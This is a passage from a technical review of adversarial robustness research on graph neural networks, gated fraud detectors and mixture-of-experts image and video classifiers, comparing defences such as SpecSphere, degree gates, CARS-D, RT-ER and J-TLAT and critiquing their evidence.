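| GAT with adversarial training | 81.8 | 79.7 | 71.6 | 80.0 |
| SpecSphere with adversarial training | 82.7 | 81.1 | 74.5 | 81.3 |

Most of the improvement under Metattack comes from adversarial training, which adds about 13 points to both GAT and SpecSphere. Combining the branches adds about 3 points over GAT, with or without adversarial training. The revision reports similar figures for SpecSphere under Metattack, 60.0% without adversarial training and 75.0% with it. The best single branch with adversarial training reaches 71.6%.

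The combination helps more on Chameleon. With adversarial training and the same pair of branches, SpecSphere reached 39.4% under Metattack, while the GCN and GAT reached 34.4% and 34.1%. Some of this gain could come from the model's size, since two branches roughly double the number of parameters. A comparison with a single branch of twice the size would help separate the two effects.

The benefit is small on undamaged graphs. Choi and Kim combined two stronger GNNs, LSGNN and TFE-GNN, and tested the combination on six graphs. The gains over the better of the two models ranged from 0 to 0.5 points, often no larger than the variation between runs. Any case for the design therefore depends mainly on its performance under attack.

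#### How much comes from the gate

To test how much learning to combine the branches helps, Choi and Kim replaced the learned combination with a simple average. On Cora, the average did worse than the full model but better than some of the other reduced versions. They show this in a chart without exact figures, so it is unclear how much better the learned combination is. If the difference is small, the average may be the safer choice, because it has no gate that an attacker could manipulate.

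This test also does not measure the effect of the gradient signals, which the original gate does not use. Measuring that effect would require comparing the revised gate with one that takes only the embeddings as input, while keeping the branches and training the same. Another test could shuffle the gradient sizes among the nodes. If accuracy under attack stayed the same, the gate would not be using them to identify fragile nodes. Choi and colleagues report no experiment that isolates the signals' contribution.

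*DSGNN Dual Shield Defense for Robust Graph Neural Networks* also processes the graph along two paths and combines them adaptively. It reports an average accuracy of 81.24% on Cora under several attacks, higher than GNNGuard and four other defences. This is encouraging for two-path designs, but an average over attacks doesn't show how much the adaptive combination contributes.

#### Comparison with other defences

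Choi and Kim also compared the adversarially trained SpecSphere with three GNNs designed for robustness. GNNGuard is meant to reduce the influence of suspicious edges, RUNG limits the effect of outliers when combining neighbours, and UnGSL uses uncertainty estimates to adjust the graph's edges. The table shows their accuracy under Metattack.

| Model | Cora | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 74.1 | 41.3 |
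| RUNG | 75.5 | 42.8 |
| UnGSL | 78.4 | 42.1 |
| SpecSphere | 74.5 | 41.9 |

RUNG and UnGSL beat SpecSphere on both graphs, with UnGSL ahead by almost 4 points on Cora. The order on Chameleon is less certain, because another of Choi and Kim's tables gives 43.2% for what appears to be the same SpecSphere model under the same attack, which would put SpecSphere first.

SpecSphere did better than all three on both graphs when edges were removed at random or features were attacked. On Cora, it reached 81.3% under the feature attack, compared with 79.3% for UnGSL. But SpecSphere was trained on feature attacks of the same size, and Choi and Kim do not list adversarial training for the other three. Its lead under the feature attack may therefore come more from this training than from a better architecture.

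#### Attacks before and after training

Metattack is a poisoning attack, so it changes the graph before the model trains on it. SpecSphere's certificate assumes that the attacker changes the input after training, while the model's parameters stay fixed. Poisoning can change the parameters of both branches and the gate, so even a correct version of the certificate would not cover it, and the Metattack results cannot confirm the certificate.

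Guarantees against poisoning need other methods. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) presents one that covers changes to edges, nodes and features during training. A common approach for images splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions, so that a few altered examples can affect only some of the models. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* reports that this approach fails on common graph datasets because they have too few labels and edges to split effectively. Splitting Cora's 140 training labels into 50 parts, for example, would leave fewer than three labels per part on average.

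#### Could an attacker target the gate?

Li and Wang note that new attacks soon break defences that lack a guarantee, because attackers adapt to them. An adaptive attack on SpecSphere would target the gradient signals as well as the branches. Metattack typically selects edge changes using a simpler substitute model, so those changes are not specifically chosen to exploit the gate. A PGD attack can compute each feature's effect through the whole model, including the gate, but it will leave out the effect of changing the gradient sizes if it treats them as fixed numbers.

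An attacker might be able to change the sensitivity signal by adding a single edge. Suppose an unlabelled node has no labelled nodes nearby, so its feature gradient in the spatial branch is zero. If the attacker connects it to a labelled node that the branch classifies badly, its features affect that node's loss, and its gradient can rise sharply. A gate that has learned to give the spatial branch less weight when gradients are large will then shift weight to the spectral branch, so the attacker would choose an unlabelled node that the spectral branch misclassifies.

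Testing this would require an attack that recomputes the gradient signals after each change and searches for changes that move the gate towards the worse branch. Choi and colleagues did not include such an attack, so their results do not show whether the gradient signals help protect the model or give an attacker another way to attack it.

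## A gate that ignores sparse connections in fraud detection

SpecSphere gives no estimate of how hard it would be for an attacker to forge its gradient signals. For the degree gate that Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim study in fraud detection, the difficulty depends on how many links a fraudster has to change and how hard each one is to change.

### Links with prices

Fraud graphs often have several kinds of link, called relations. YelpChi, a set of about 46,000 reviews, has three. It links two reviews if they come from the same user, cover the same product in the same month, or give the same product the same rating. A typical detector averages the features of a node's neighbours separately for each relation, then combines these averages with the node's own features into a fraud score.

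After training, each fraudster can change its own links within an effort budget B. The effort required depends on the relation and on whether the fraudster is adding a link or deleting one to an accomplice. In a scenario where identities are easy to obtain, a same-user link on YelpChi takes 2 units to add and 0.5 to delete, while a same-month link takes 1 to add and 4 to delete. A budget of 2 therefore allows one new same-user link, two new same-month links or four deletions of same-user links. In a second scenario, identity checks raise the effort of adding or deleting a same-user link to 25 units. The units are relative, so doubling all the values along with the budget changes nothing.

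A detector's feature-only counterpart is the same type of model without the links. The detector is in a *trust trap* if it beats this counterpart on clean data but does no better under the worst attack the budget allows. Its trap threshold is the smallest budget that puts it in the trap.

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim use ROC-AUC (AUC below) to measure how well a detector ranks fraudulent nodes above honest ones. They report it on a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing scores 0.5. The table shows three detectors on YelpChi with cheap identities and a budget of 2.

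| Detector | Without links | With links, clean | With links, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.771 | 0.798 | 0.181 |
| Neural network | 0.836 | 0.915 | 0.043 |
| Boosted trees | 0.935 | 0.960 | 0.442 |

The links improve all three detectors on clean data but leave them vulnerable to attack. Under attack, the neural network rates the fraudulent review as less suspicious than the honest one in about 96% of pairs. Training it on attacks at the same prices raises its AUC under attack to 0.679, still well below the 0.836 it reaches without links.

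Across six detectors, five graphs and three combinations of price and budget, 58 of 90 settings were trust traps. The attacked detector performed worse than its feature-only counterpart in 88 settings, but in 30 of those the links had not clearly improved performance on clean data.

The attacked figures for the linear detector are exact. For fixed numbers of added and deleted links, the best attack adds the most honest-looking neighbours and deletes the most suspicious accomplices, and an algorithm can then find the best way to split the budget between relations. For neural networks and trees, the figures come from the strongest attacks that Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim could find, so the true worst case may be lower. The trees' attacked AUC on YelpChi is between a guaranteed minimum of 0.070 and the measured 0.442. Of 20 such ranges for nonlinear detectors trained on clean data, 17 were wider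 than 0.05. Finding a stronger attack would not remove a trap, because it would only lower the AUC further.

The attacker in these tests has full knowledge of the detector and of which labelled nodes are honest. When the attacker had to plan the changes on a substitute model, the trees' AUC on YelpChi was 0.742, still below the feature-only figure. On Tolokers, a graph of crowd workers who share tasks, the trees scored 0.737 under this weaker attack, slightly above the 0.729 they reached without links.

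### One link can replace an empty average

If a node has d neighbours with average value x̄, adding a neighbour with value v changes the average by

(v − x̄)/(d + 1).

Suppose high values suggest fraud, and a fraudster has ten neighbours whose values average 0.6. A link to a very honest-looking node with a value of −2 lowers the average by 2.6/11, to 0.36. For a fraudster with no neighbours, the detector sets the average to 0, and the same link lowers it to −2.

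The results on Tolokers fit this explanation. With two changes per node, the neural network's AUC was 0.103 for banned workers with one or two links, 0.420 for those with three to nine, and 0.743 for those with ten or more.

Isolated nodes can make links dangerous even when the links were never useful. In FDCompCN, a graph of Chinese listed companies, 70–91% of the fraudulent firms have no neighbours in each relation. On clean data, the neural network had an AUC of 0.631 with links and 0.715 without them, so it was not in a trust trap. An attack with a budget of 2 still cut its AUC to 0.003.

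The degree gate protects isolated nodes, because a relation contributes 0 to the score of any node with fewer than τ links of that type. With τ = 3, two new links leave an isolated fraudster's gate shut and have no effect, while a third opens it. Closing the gate of a fraudster with ten links takes eight deletions. If adding a link costs c⁺ and deleting one costs c⁻, the prices are

- c⁺(τ − d) to open a closed gate
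- c⁻(d − τ + 1) to close an open one.

### Why a gate can beat any single weight

Without a gate, a designer can drop a relation or change its weight, but either choice applies to every node. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim's first theorem gives conditions under which a gate does better than both. It concerns a linear detector with the score

w₀·x + w·x̄ if d ≥ τ, and w₀·x otherwise,

where x is the node's own feature and w is the relation's weight.

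The theorem assumes a random graph with one relation. Features centre on m for fraudulent nodes and −m for honest ones. A share π₀ of each class is isolated, and every other node has d links. Fraudsters make up a share p of a connected fraudulent node's neighbours and a smaller share q of a connected honest node's neighbours. The attacker adds links to nodes whose features average −(m + δ), where δ ≥ 0, so these nodes look on average at least as honest as a typical honest node.

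Suppose the attacker can add b links per node, where 1 ≤ b < τ ≤ d, and cannot afford to close the gate. Suppose also that b is below 2m(p − q)d/(2mq + δ), the number of added links that would erase the relation's signal at connected nodes. Then:

1. For every positive weight w, the detector has a higher worst-case AUC with the gate than without it.
2. Some positive weight makes the gated detector better than dropping the relation.
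3. These limits on τ are sharp. If b ≥ τ, the gate makes no difference to the worst case, and if τ > d, the gated detector is never better than dropping the relation.

For example, take m = 1, δ = 1, p = 0.8, q = 0.2, d = 10 and τ = 3, with half the nodes isolated. The attacker can add two links, well below the 8.6 needed to erase the signal. The table shows the relation's average contribution to the score, before multiplying by w.

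| Node | Clean | Attacked, no gate | Attacked, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, connected | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Fraudulent, isolated | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Honest, connected | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Honest, isolated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gate changes only the row for isolated fraudsters. It keeps their scores higher without changing any other node's score, so the ranking improves. This proves the first part of the theorem.

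Setting w = 0 drops the relation. Raising w slightly from zero increases the AUC if fraudulent nodes average higher than honest ones, and lowers it if they average lower. With the gate, the averages are 0.08 for fraudulent nodes and −0.3 for honest ones, so a small weight helps. Without the gate, the average for fraudulent nodes is −0.92, so a small weight hurts. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim calculated that the best weight without a gate was zero in all 36 settings where at least half the nodes were isolated.

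The third part follows from how averages work. If the attacker can add three links to an isolated fraudster, the gate opens and the average is −2, the same as one link achieves without a gate. The gate therefore triples the number of links the attack needs, but gives no protection against an attacker who can add that many. A threshold of 11 would be too high, because no node in the clean data has that many links, so the relation would affect a score only if an attacker opened the gate.

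Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim checked this on simulated graphs with τ = 3. The table gives the worst-case AUC when half the nodes are isolated on the relation and 85% of a connected fraudster's neighbours are also fraudulent. "Tuned weight" means they scaled the relation's weight on validation nodes under attack.

| Detector | Two links affordable | Four links affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Relation dropped | 0.717 | 0.717 |
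| No gate, trained weight | 0.243 | 0.132 |
| Gate, trained weight | 0.630 | 0.133 |
| No gate, tuned weight | 0.712 | 0.712 |
| Gate, tuned weight | 0.733 | 0.716 |

When a fraudster can form two links, the gate prevents most of the damage, but the detector still does worse than one that doesn't use the relation, unless the relation's weight is also tuned, because ordinary training on clean data sets that weight too high. When a fraudster can form four links, the gate has almost no effect on a detector that uses the trained weight, as the theorem predicts.

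The proof has a gap because it considers only an attacker who adds links. In the earlier example, suppose the threshold is changed to τ = 2 and the attacker can either add one link or delete eight. Closing the gate takes nine deletions, so the theorem's conditions hold. But a fraudster with eight accomplices among ten neighbours can delete the links to all eight and keep two honest neighbours. The gate stays open and the average falls to −1, below the −0.6 of connected honest nodes, so giving the relation a small weight now lowers the AUC. The second part of the theorem therefore also requires that the attacker cannot delete enough links to erase the signal. In the simulated check, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim prevented the attacker from deleting links in the relation.

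### Choosing which relation to harden

A platform can also make links harder to change, for example by verifying accounts. To decide where to start, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim calculate each relation's exposure, the damage that one unit of budget can do. For added links in a linear detector, it is roughly

w·(x̄ − v)/(c⁺·(d + 1)).

Suppose two relations have the same weight and x̄ − v is 2.6 for both. Fraudsters have three same-user links, and adding another costs 2. They have 25 same-month links, and adding another costs 1. The exposures are 2.6/(2 × 4) ≈ 0.33 for same-user links and 2.6/(1 × 26) = 0.1 for same-month links. Same-user links are the better target, although they cost twice as much, because a new one is averaged with only three others instead of 25.

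Hardening a relation helps only if every cheapest successful attack uses it. In one of Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim's simulated graphs, the cheapest attack deletes all of a fraudster's identity links to accomplices (3.2 on average) and adds an average of 0.72 links of another type, which cost 2 each. If each change to an identity link costs c, the trap threshold is about 3.2c + 1.45, or 14.2 at c = 4. But an attack that uses only the other two relations costs 30.4 regardless of c, so raising c above about 9 doesn't help further.

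To test exposure as a guide, they multiplied the prices of one relation at a time by 1,000 and recalculated the linear detector's trap threshold. The threshold stayed the same in 85% of the 146 changes. They then compared several rules for choosing the relation to harden in 16 cases.

| Rule | Best choice, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Highest exposure per unit cost | 15 |
| Cheapest relation to change | 7 |
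| Most informative relation | 5 |
| Largest weight | 4 |
| Exact analysis with equal prices | 4 |

The exposure rule measures how far one change lowers the score, divides that drop by the price of the change, and averages the result over fraudulent nodes. It does not require running an attack. The analysis that assumes equal prices computes the thresholds exactly and performs poorly only because it ignores the differences in price.

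However, YelpChi was the only real graph among the 16 cases, and the rule may work well only for linear detectors. When Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim used the same rule to choose a relation for boosted trees, the choice was the best one on only two of five graphs.

### Where gates helped on real graphs

To test the gate outside the theorem's setting, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim gave a linear detector the nodes' features and one relation at a time. They used 14 relations from the five datasets and three from a simulated graph. They tested each relation with five budgets from 1 to 20 and two sets of prices, for a total of 170 cases. In each case, they chose the gate's threshold and the relation's weight on validation nodes. They counted a case as a win if the gated detector's test AUC beat both the best ungated version and the feature-only detector by more than 0.002.

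The gate had 14 wins, 134 ties and 22 losses. All the wins came from two relations. One was same-user links on YelpChi, where 82% of fraudulent reviews are isolated and the largest gain was 0.021. The other was same-card links in S-FFSD, a set of simulated card transactions, where 26% of fraudulent transactions are isolated and the largest gain was 0.061. The losses, which were as large as 0.022, occurred because the settings that worked best on validation nodes did not always work best on test nodes.

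The theorem predicts a gain only when a relation is informative and leaves some fraudsters isolated. The links on Tolokers raise the linear detector's clean AUC by 0.047, but no banned worker in the test set is isolated. FDCompCN has many isolated firms but no informative links. The gate did not outperform the alternatives on either graph.

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim treat this pattern as confirmation of the theorem, but ten of the 14 wins involve no attack. They come from the scenario with identity checks, where changing a same-user or same-card link takes 25 units of the attacker's budget, which is never more than 20. The theorem requires an attacker who can add at least one link. In those ten cases, the gate must have improved accuracy on unaltered links, possibly because an average over one or two neighbours is noisy. At most four of the wins are evidence of robustness, and one of those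 is on the simulated transactions.

### When the prices are wrong

Putting a price on manipulation lets us ask how hard a signal must be to manipulate before a detector can safely use it. With cheap identities, the linear detector that uses only same-user links on YelpChi has a trap threshold of 2, so both prices would have to be ten times as high for it to withstand a budget of 20. A platform can compare the required prices with what it knows about fake accounts.

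Gates designed for random damage don't have this drawback. In *Gating and Learnable Temperature for Graph Attention Mechanisms*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a gate to graph attention networks. The gate multiplies each feature by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the node's own representation. Their theorem covers the case where large random noise replaces some features. An ideal gate, which sets exactly those features to zero, removes most of the noise from the attention scores but keeps the average difference between same-class and different-class neighbours.

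The ideal gate is given information about which features are bad, whereas a learned gate has to infer this from the damaged features themselves. The experiment by Ma and colleagues doesn't test whether a learned gate can do this, because they set the missing features to zero, as the ideal gate would have done. Even a gate that filters random noise well might fail against a fraudster who chooses features that keep it open. With the degree gate, the designer can calculate how much a fraudster would have to spend to open it, but only if the designer knows what links cost.

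None of the prices in Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim's study comes from operational data, and a wrong price can make a detector much less accurate. On YelpChi, their method for choosing relations planned a tree detector on the assumption that identities would be checked. If that assumption was right, the links raised the worst-case AUC from 0.933 to 0.948. If identities were cheap, a budget of 2 cut the worst-case AUC to 0.417.

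In a broader test, the method received price estimates that were typically wrong by a factor of up to about 2.7. The resulting linear detector did worse than its feature-only counterpart in 11 of 40 trials, by as much as 0.673. Planning for prices up to 20 times lower than the estimates prevented every such failure, but the average gain was then zero. Even with the true prices, the average gain was only 0.003.

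The method, CARS-D, uses a simple model of the attack to propose one set of relations and one set of gates. It then attacks the two resulting detectors and the feature-only one on validation nodes, and keeps whichever does best. On the five datasets, it returned the feature-only detector in 82% of 225 selections. Adding the gated option made no difference to the average AUC. Testing every possible set of relations on validation nodes worked just as well as CARS-D in all 50 comparisons.

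The validation step is essential. When Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim used the proposed gates without it, the detectors lost 0.054 AUC on average compared with the feature-only ones, and 0.579 in the worst case. But validation gives only a weak formal guarantee when there are few known fraudsters. With K candidates and n₊ fraudulent and n₋ honest validation nodes, the chosen detector is, with 95% probability, at most 2ε below the best candidate under the tested attacks, where

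ε = √((1/n₊ + 1/n₋)·log(40K)/2).

The FDCompCN validation set has about 112 fraudulent and 950 honest firms. With three candidates, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.31, but the observed differences between validation and test AUC were much smaller.

CARS-D did better on simulated graphs with 4 to 12 relations, where it beat the feature-only detector by 0.112 on average. Ignoring price differences reduced the gain to 0.076, but removing the gated option did not change it. The benefit therefore came from using prices to choose relations, and the gates added nothing measurable. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim recommend that platforms without price information leave the links out.

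## Attacks on the router and on the experts in image, video and graph models

A degree gate follows a fixed rule, so its designer can count the links needed to open it. In most mixtures of experts, the gate is a neural network, and researchers have to attack it to learn how easily its routing changes. Several groups have attacked image, video and graph classifiers to find out whether the router or the experts fail first. Their results differ, largely because some attacked the router much more effectively than others.

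### What an attack on one part can measure

An attack on the router changes the input slightly to shift the router's weights as far as possible. An attack on the experts changes the input to make them misclassify it while the router's weights stay at their original values. An attack on the whole model raises the loss of the final output and can exploit the router or the experts. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under an attack.

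Robust accuracy under any one attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might find changes that this one missed. An attack on the whole model can use any change that an attack on one part could find within the same budget, so if it does less damage, its search must have failed. This happens easily with top-1 routing. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, but the choice of expert changes abruptly, so the gradient doesn't reflect what would happen after a switch.

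Attacks on the router and on the experts also have different goals. A router attack succeeds whenever it changes the routing weights, even if the newly selected expert gives the right answer. High accuracy under such an attack can mean either that the router is stable or that the experts are interchangeable. Counting how often the selected expert changes would distinguish these cases.

### Why ordinary adversarial training can fail

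How routing divides the data partly determines whether it makes a model more or less sensitive to small changes in the input. In 2022, Puigcerver and colleagues compared a single linear model with a set of linear experts, each trained on a fixed share of the data. If the shares vary in unrelated directions, each of E experts can be less sensitive than the single model by a factor of √E. Suppose half the data vary only along the first coordinate and the other half only along the second, and the target always equals the coordinate that varies. The single model has to compute x₁ + x₂, so a diagonal step changes its output by √2 times the step's length. Each expert uses only one coordinate, so its output changes by at most the step's length.

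The comparison reverses on other data. If the inputs are 1 and −1 and the target is 1 for both, two experts can fit them with slopes of 1 and −1. The best single model without a constant term has a slope of 0, so it is less sensitive, but only because it outputs 0 for both inputs and fits neither. The analysis also fixes the routing, so it leaves out any damage from switching experts.

Puigcerver and colleagues tested vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and found that mixtures were still more robust than dense networks after adversarial training. Zhang, Cai and colleagues found the opposite in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), using a different design whose experts are subsets of the channels in each layer of a convolutional network. A router in each layer picks one subset, and the choices form a path through the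 network. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The small network is the same size as one path through the mixture.

| Architecture | Full network | Small network | Mixture, ordinary adversarial training | Mixture, AdvMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.1 | 48.0 | 44.9 | 51.8 |
| WRN-28-10 | 51.8 | 49.1 | 46.2 | 55.7 |
| VGG-16 | 46.2 | 43.7 | 41.4 | 49.8 |
| DenseNet | 44.5 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 39.7 |

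Ordinary adversarial training left every mixture less robust than the small network, even though the mixtures have more parameters. To find out why, Zhang, Cai and colleagues first trained only the routers of a ResNet-18 mixture against attacks. This raised robust accuracy from 0% to 38%, still well below the small network's 48%. The attack left the choice of experts unchanged in every layer for 76% of the test images, but the mixture still misclassified 58% of those images, so stable routing was not enough to make it robust.

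They then trained the experts against attacks as well. This made the model as a whole more robust but undid some of the routers' gains in stability. Their remedy, AdvMoE, alternates between adapting the routers to the current experts and training the experts with the adapted routers, computing new attacks for each step. The resulting mixtures beat the full network by 1.7 to 3.9 points on three architectures, with less than half the computation per image. On DenseNet, AdvMoE improved the mixture by 8.3 points but left it 4.8 points behind the full network.

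### Experts as the weaker part in image classifiers

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that attacks on the experts did far more damage than attacks on the router. For each model, they report accuracy on clean images and robust accuracy under attacks on the router, the experts and the whole model. Their mixtures have four experts and a single-layer top-1 router. On CIFAR-10, the experts are ResNet-18 networks, and the attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On TinyImageNet, the experts are small pretrained vision transformers, and the limit is 2.

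They used a 50-step PGD attack and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and training | Attack | Clean | Router | Experts | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | PGD | 92.1 | 54.7 | 3.1 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | AutoAttack | 92.1 | 55.2 | 3.0 | 14.3 |
| TinyImageNet, ordinary | PGD | 82.1 | 59.0 | 29.2 | 34.5 |
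| TinyImageNet, ordinary | AutoAttack | 82.1 | 59.0 | 26.1 | 14.2 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | PGD | 79.1 | 78.9 | 73.9 | 53.7 |

With ordinary training, the attack on the experts always does more damage than the attack on the router. Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute this to the experts' greater complexity. Another reason may be that only the attack on the experts tries to cause misclassification.

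Under a PGD attack on the whole CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 52.5%. When the attack was computed with a smooth average in place of top-1 routing, accuracy fell to 46.0%, still far above the 3.1% under the expert attack. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore judge a single mixture by the lowest of its three robust accuracies.

The adversarially trained mixture in the last row loses 5 points under the expert attack and almost none under the router attack, but 25 points when the attack targets the whole model. The finding that experts are the weak part therefore applies mainly to undefended mixtures.

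On TinyImageNet, the adversarially trained mixture scored 70.8% on clean images and 83.8% under the router attack, which is hard to interpret. An attack designed only to change the routing could correct a few mistakes by accident, but a 13-point gain is implausibly large.

#### Training the second-choice expert

Ordinary adversarial training was also unstable. Between the 80th and 90th passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, clean accuracy fell by more than 20 points and robust accuracy by more than 10. Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute this to altered images that make the router switch to experts that may have had little training against attacks.

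Their method, RT-ER, also trains the expert with the second-highest router weight. It adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the difference between this expert's predictions on the clean and altered versions of an image. On CIFAR-10, RT-ER raised the lowest robust accuracy under PGD from 53.7% to 69.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%. Increasing the penalty's weight from 1 to 6 raised robust accuracy, but at 9 the model did no better than guessing. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest that such a strong penalty makes experts preserve their initial outputs before they have learned anything useful.

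#### Blending a standard and a robust mixture

RT-ER is much less accurate on clean images than the standard mixture, which scores 92.1%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore blend the outputs of a standard mixture S and a robust mixture R:

D(x) = (1 − α)·S(x) + α·R(x), with α between 0.5 and 1.

If the outputs are probabilities, an attack can at worst make S give a wrong class a probability of 1 and the right class 0. Suppose R still favours the right class over that wrong class by a margin m. The blend's margin is then at least αm − (1 − α), so it keeps the right answer if

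m > (1 − α)/α.

At α = 0.5, R needs a margin of 1, so it would have to predict with complete confidence. The required margin falls to 0.43 at α = 0.7 and 0.11 at α = 0.9.

The robust mixture's margin can also shrink under attack, and the paper bounds how fast. The bounds assume that the router's weights change gradually, so they do not cover the top-1 routers in the experiments. Like SpecSphere's original certificate, the formula for a single mixture also fails to account for two class scores moving in opposite directions.

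The joint version, JTDMoE, alternates between training R against attacks and training both mixtures to classify clean images through the blend. The table shows CIFAR-10 results, with α = 0.7 for the blends. Each robust figure is the lowest across all the attack targets tested. For a single mixture, the targets were the whole model, the router and the experts. For a blend, they were the whole model and each of its two mixtures.

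| Model | Clean | Lowest under PGD | Lowest under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvMoE | 76.8 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| RT-ER | 77.8 | 69.1 | 54.4 |
| Blend of separately trained mixtures | 89.8 | 52.9 | 14.3 |
| Blend with joint training | 92.3 | 68.7 | 45.6 |

The AutoAttack figure for RT-ER comes from a version with 75.9% clean accuracy. The jointly trained blend is about 9 points less robust than RT-ER under AutoAttack but at least 14 points more accurate on clean images, and it has to run two mixtures. Joint training matters a great deal on CIFAR-10, where the blend of separately trained mixtures falls to 14.3% accuracy if AutoAttack targets its standard half. On TinyImageNet, joint training raised accuracy under the same attack only from 26.9% to 28.8%, although clean accuracy rose from 80.7% to 84.9%.

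### A stronger attack on a video router

A router can look robust because nobody has tried a strong attack on it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, tested this on UCF-101, a dataset of video clips showing 101 kinds of human action. Their main model has a top-1 router and four experts, each a ResNet-18 adapted to video. It had already been adversarially trained and classified about 50% of clean clips correctly.

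The tailored attacks favour changes that have a large effect for their size and use a different step size for each frame. The router attack also steers a clip towards the expert that the router originally rated lowest, on the assumption that this expert will handle it worst. The table shows robust accuracy when the attacker can change each colour value by up to 8.

| Target | Standard PGD | Tailored attack |
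|---|---|---|
| Router | 42.2 | 18.1 |
| Experts | 32.0 | 28.1 |
| Whole model | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| Router and whole model jointly | not tested | 5.0 |

Under standard PGD, the experts look weaker than the router, as in the image study, but under the tailored attacks the router looks weaker. The router attack still reduces accuracy to 23.5% without the steering, so most of its extra strength comes from the better search for sensitive directions.

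The gap between attacks on the router and attacks on the experts narrows as the attacker's budget grows, possibly because a router attack can do little further damage once it has sent a clip to a bad expert. When each value can change by up to 14, the tailored attacks reduce accuracy to 15.8% if they target the router and 19.9% if they target the experts.

The joint attack tries both to cause misclassification and to change which expert is chosen. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses of the router and the experts add up. However, an attack on the whole model could already make the same changes to the video, so the joint attack's advantage must come from how it searches for them. With top-1 routing, the classification loss provides no gradient towards switching experts, but a separate loss term for the router does.

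#### Why the two studies disagree

The image and video studies differ in several ways. The image mixtures whose weakest part appeared to be the experts had no adversarial training, whereas the video mixture did. A video clip gives the attacker many frames to alter, and the video model was far less accurate before any attack. The router was a single layer in the image study and a small network in the video study.

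The choice of attack seems to matter most, because under standard PGD the experts look like the weaker part in both studies. Running the tailored router attack on the image mixtures would test this. The image study also supports attacking both parts together, since its adversarially trained mixture withstood attacks on the router or the experts alone far better than the attack on the whole model.

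All these attacks require full access to the model. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues altered clips to attack one mixture, then ran them through mixtures with different kinds of expert. The joint attack cut accuracy to 20% on the mixture it was built for, but only to 82% and 67% on two others.

#### Training both parts against the new attack

Wang and colleagues' defence, J-TLAT, first trains the router to keep its choice on altered clips, then the experts that the router attack exposes, and finally the whole model, repeating all three steps in each pass through the training data. The table compares it with ordinary adversarial training and with TLAT, which trains the whole model on the tailored attack without the first two steps. The figures are percentages for a budget of 8.

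| Training | Clean | Router attack | Expert attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 49.2 | 18.2 | 29.2 | 6.2 |
| TLAT | 51.7 | 26.4 | 32.0 | 9.8 |
| J-TLAT | 54.3 | 51.9 | 34.3 | 34.0 |

TLAT, which uses a better attack during training, barely improves on ordinary training under the joint attack. Most of the improvement comes from adding the steps for the router and the exposed experts. With J-TLAT, the joint attack does little more damage than the expert attack alone, so the experts are again the weaker part. The mixture uses 62% less computation than a dense alternative with almost the same clean accuracy.

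A router that ignored its input and sent every clip to the same expert would withstand any router attack, but its other experts would be useless. A test of router stability therefore also needs to measure how evenly the router uses its experts.

### Load balancing and collapsed routing

Routing collapses when a few experts receive nearly all the inputs. To prevent this, most mixture-of-experts models add a load-balancing loss, such as GraphMoE's penalty on uneven use of the experts.

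One version averages the router's weights over a batch of inputs and rewards a high entropy,

H(P) = −(P₁ ln P₁ + … + P_N ln P_N),

where Pᵢ is the average weight of expert i. With four experts, H is 1.39 if their average weights are equal and 0 if one expert receives everything. But equal averages do not guarantee useful routing. A router that assigns inputs at random, or gives every expert a weight of one quarter on every input, also reaches 1.39.

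Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Experts*, compared this entropy loss with the switch loss, which encourages an even spread of inputs across experts. They replaced individual layers or blocks of ResNet image classifiers with mixtures and trained the models on CIFAR-100. Mixtures did little for robustness under ordinary training but improved it more consistently under adversarial training. A mixture worked best late in the network, and adding a second one did not reliably help. Models that ran two experts per input were more robust than models that ran one.

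With eight experts, the switch loss failed to prevent collapse, and the router sent most test images to a few experts. The entropy loss kept several experts in use, especially during adversarial training. It also made the full mixture more robust in nearly all configurations.

The collapsed mixtures nevertheless contained some unusually robust experts. Pavlitska and colleagues switched off the router and sent every test image to one fixed expert. Three of five adversarially trained mixtures with the switch loss contained experts that did better under attack than the full mixture. The best experts reached about 25% robust accuracy, up to 7.5 points above an ordinary ResNet-18 with adversarial training. On clean images, the learned router generally did better than a fixed expert.

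Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that collapse concentrated adversarial training on a few experts, which made them more robust. Using a fixed expert also removes the router as a target, which may explain part of the gain. Pavlitska and colleagues identified the best experts from test results, so some of those experts' advantage may be luck. Choosing an expert on separate images would show how much, but luck is unlikely to explain all of it because several experts did well.

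#### Nine experts and a soft gate

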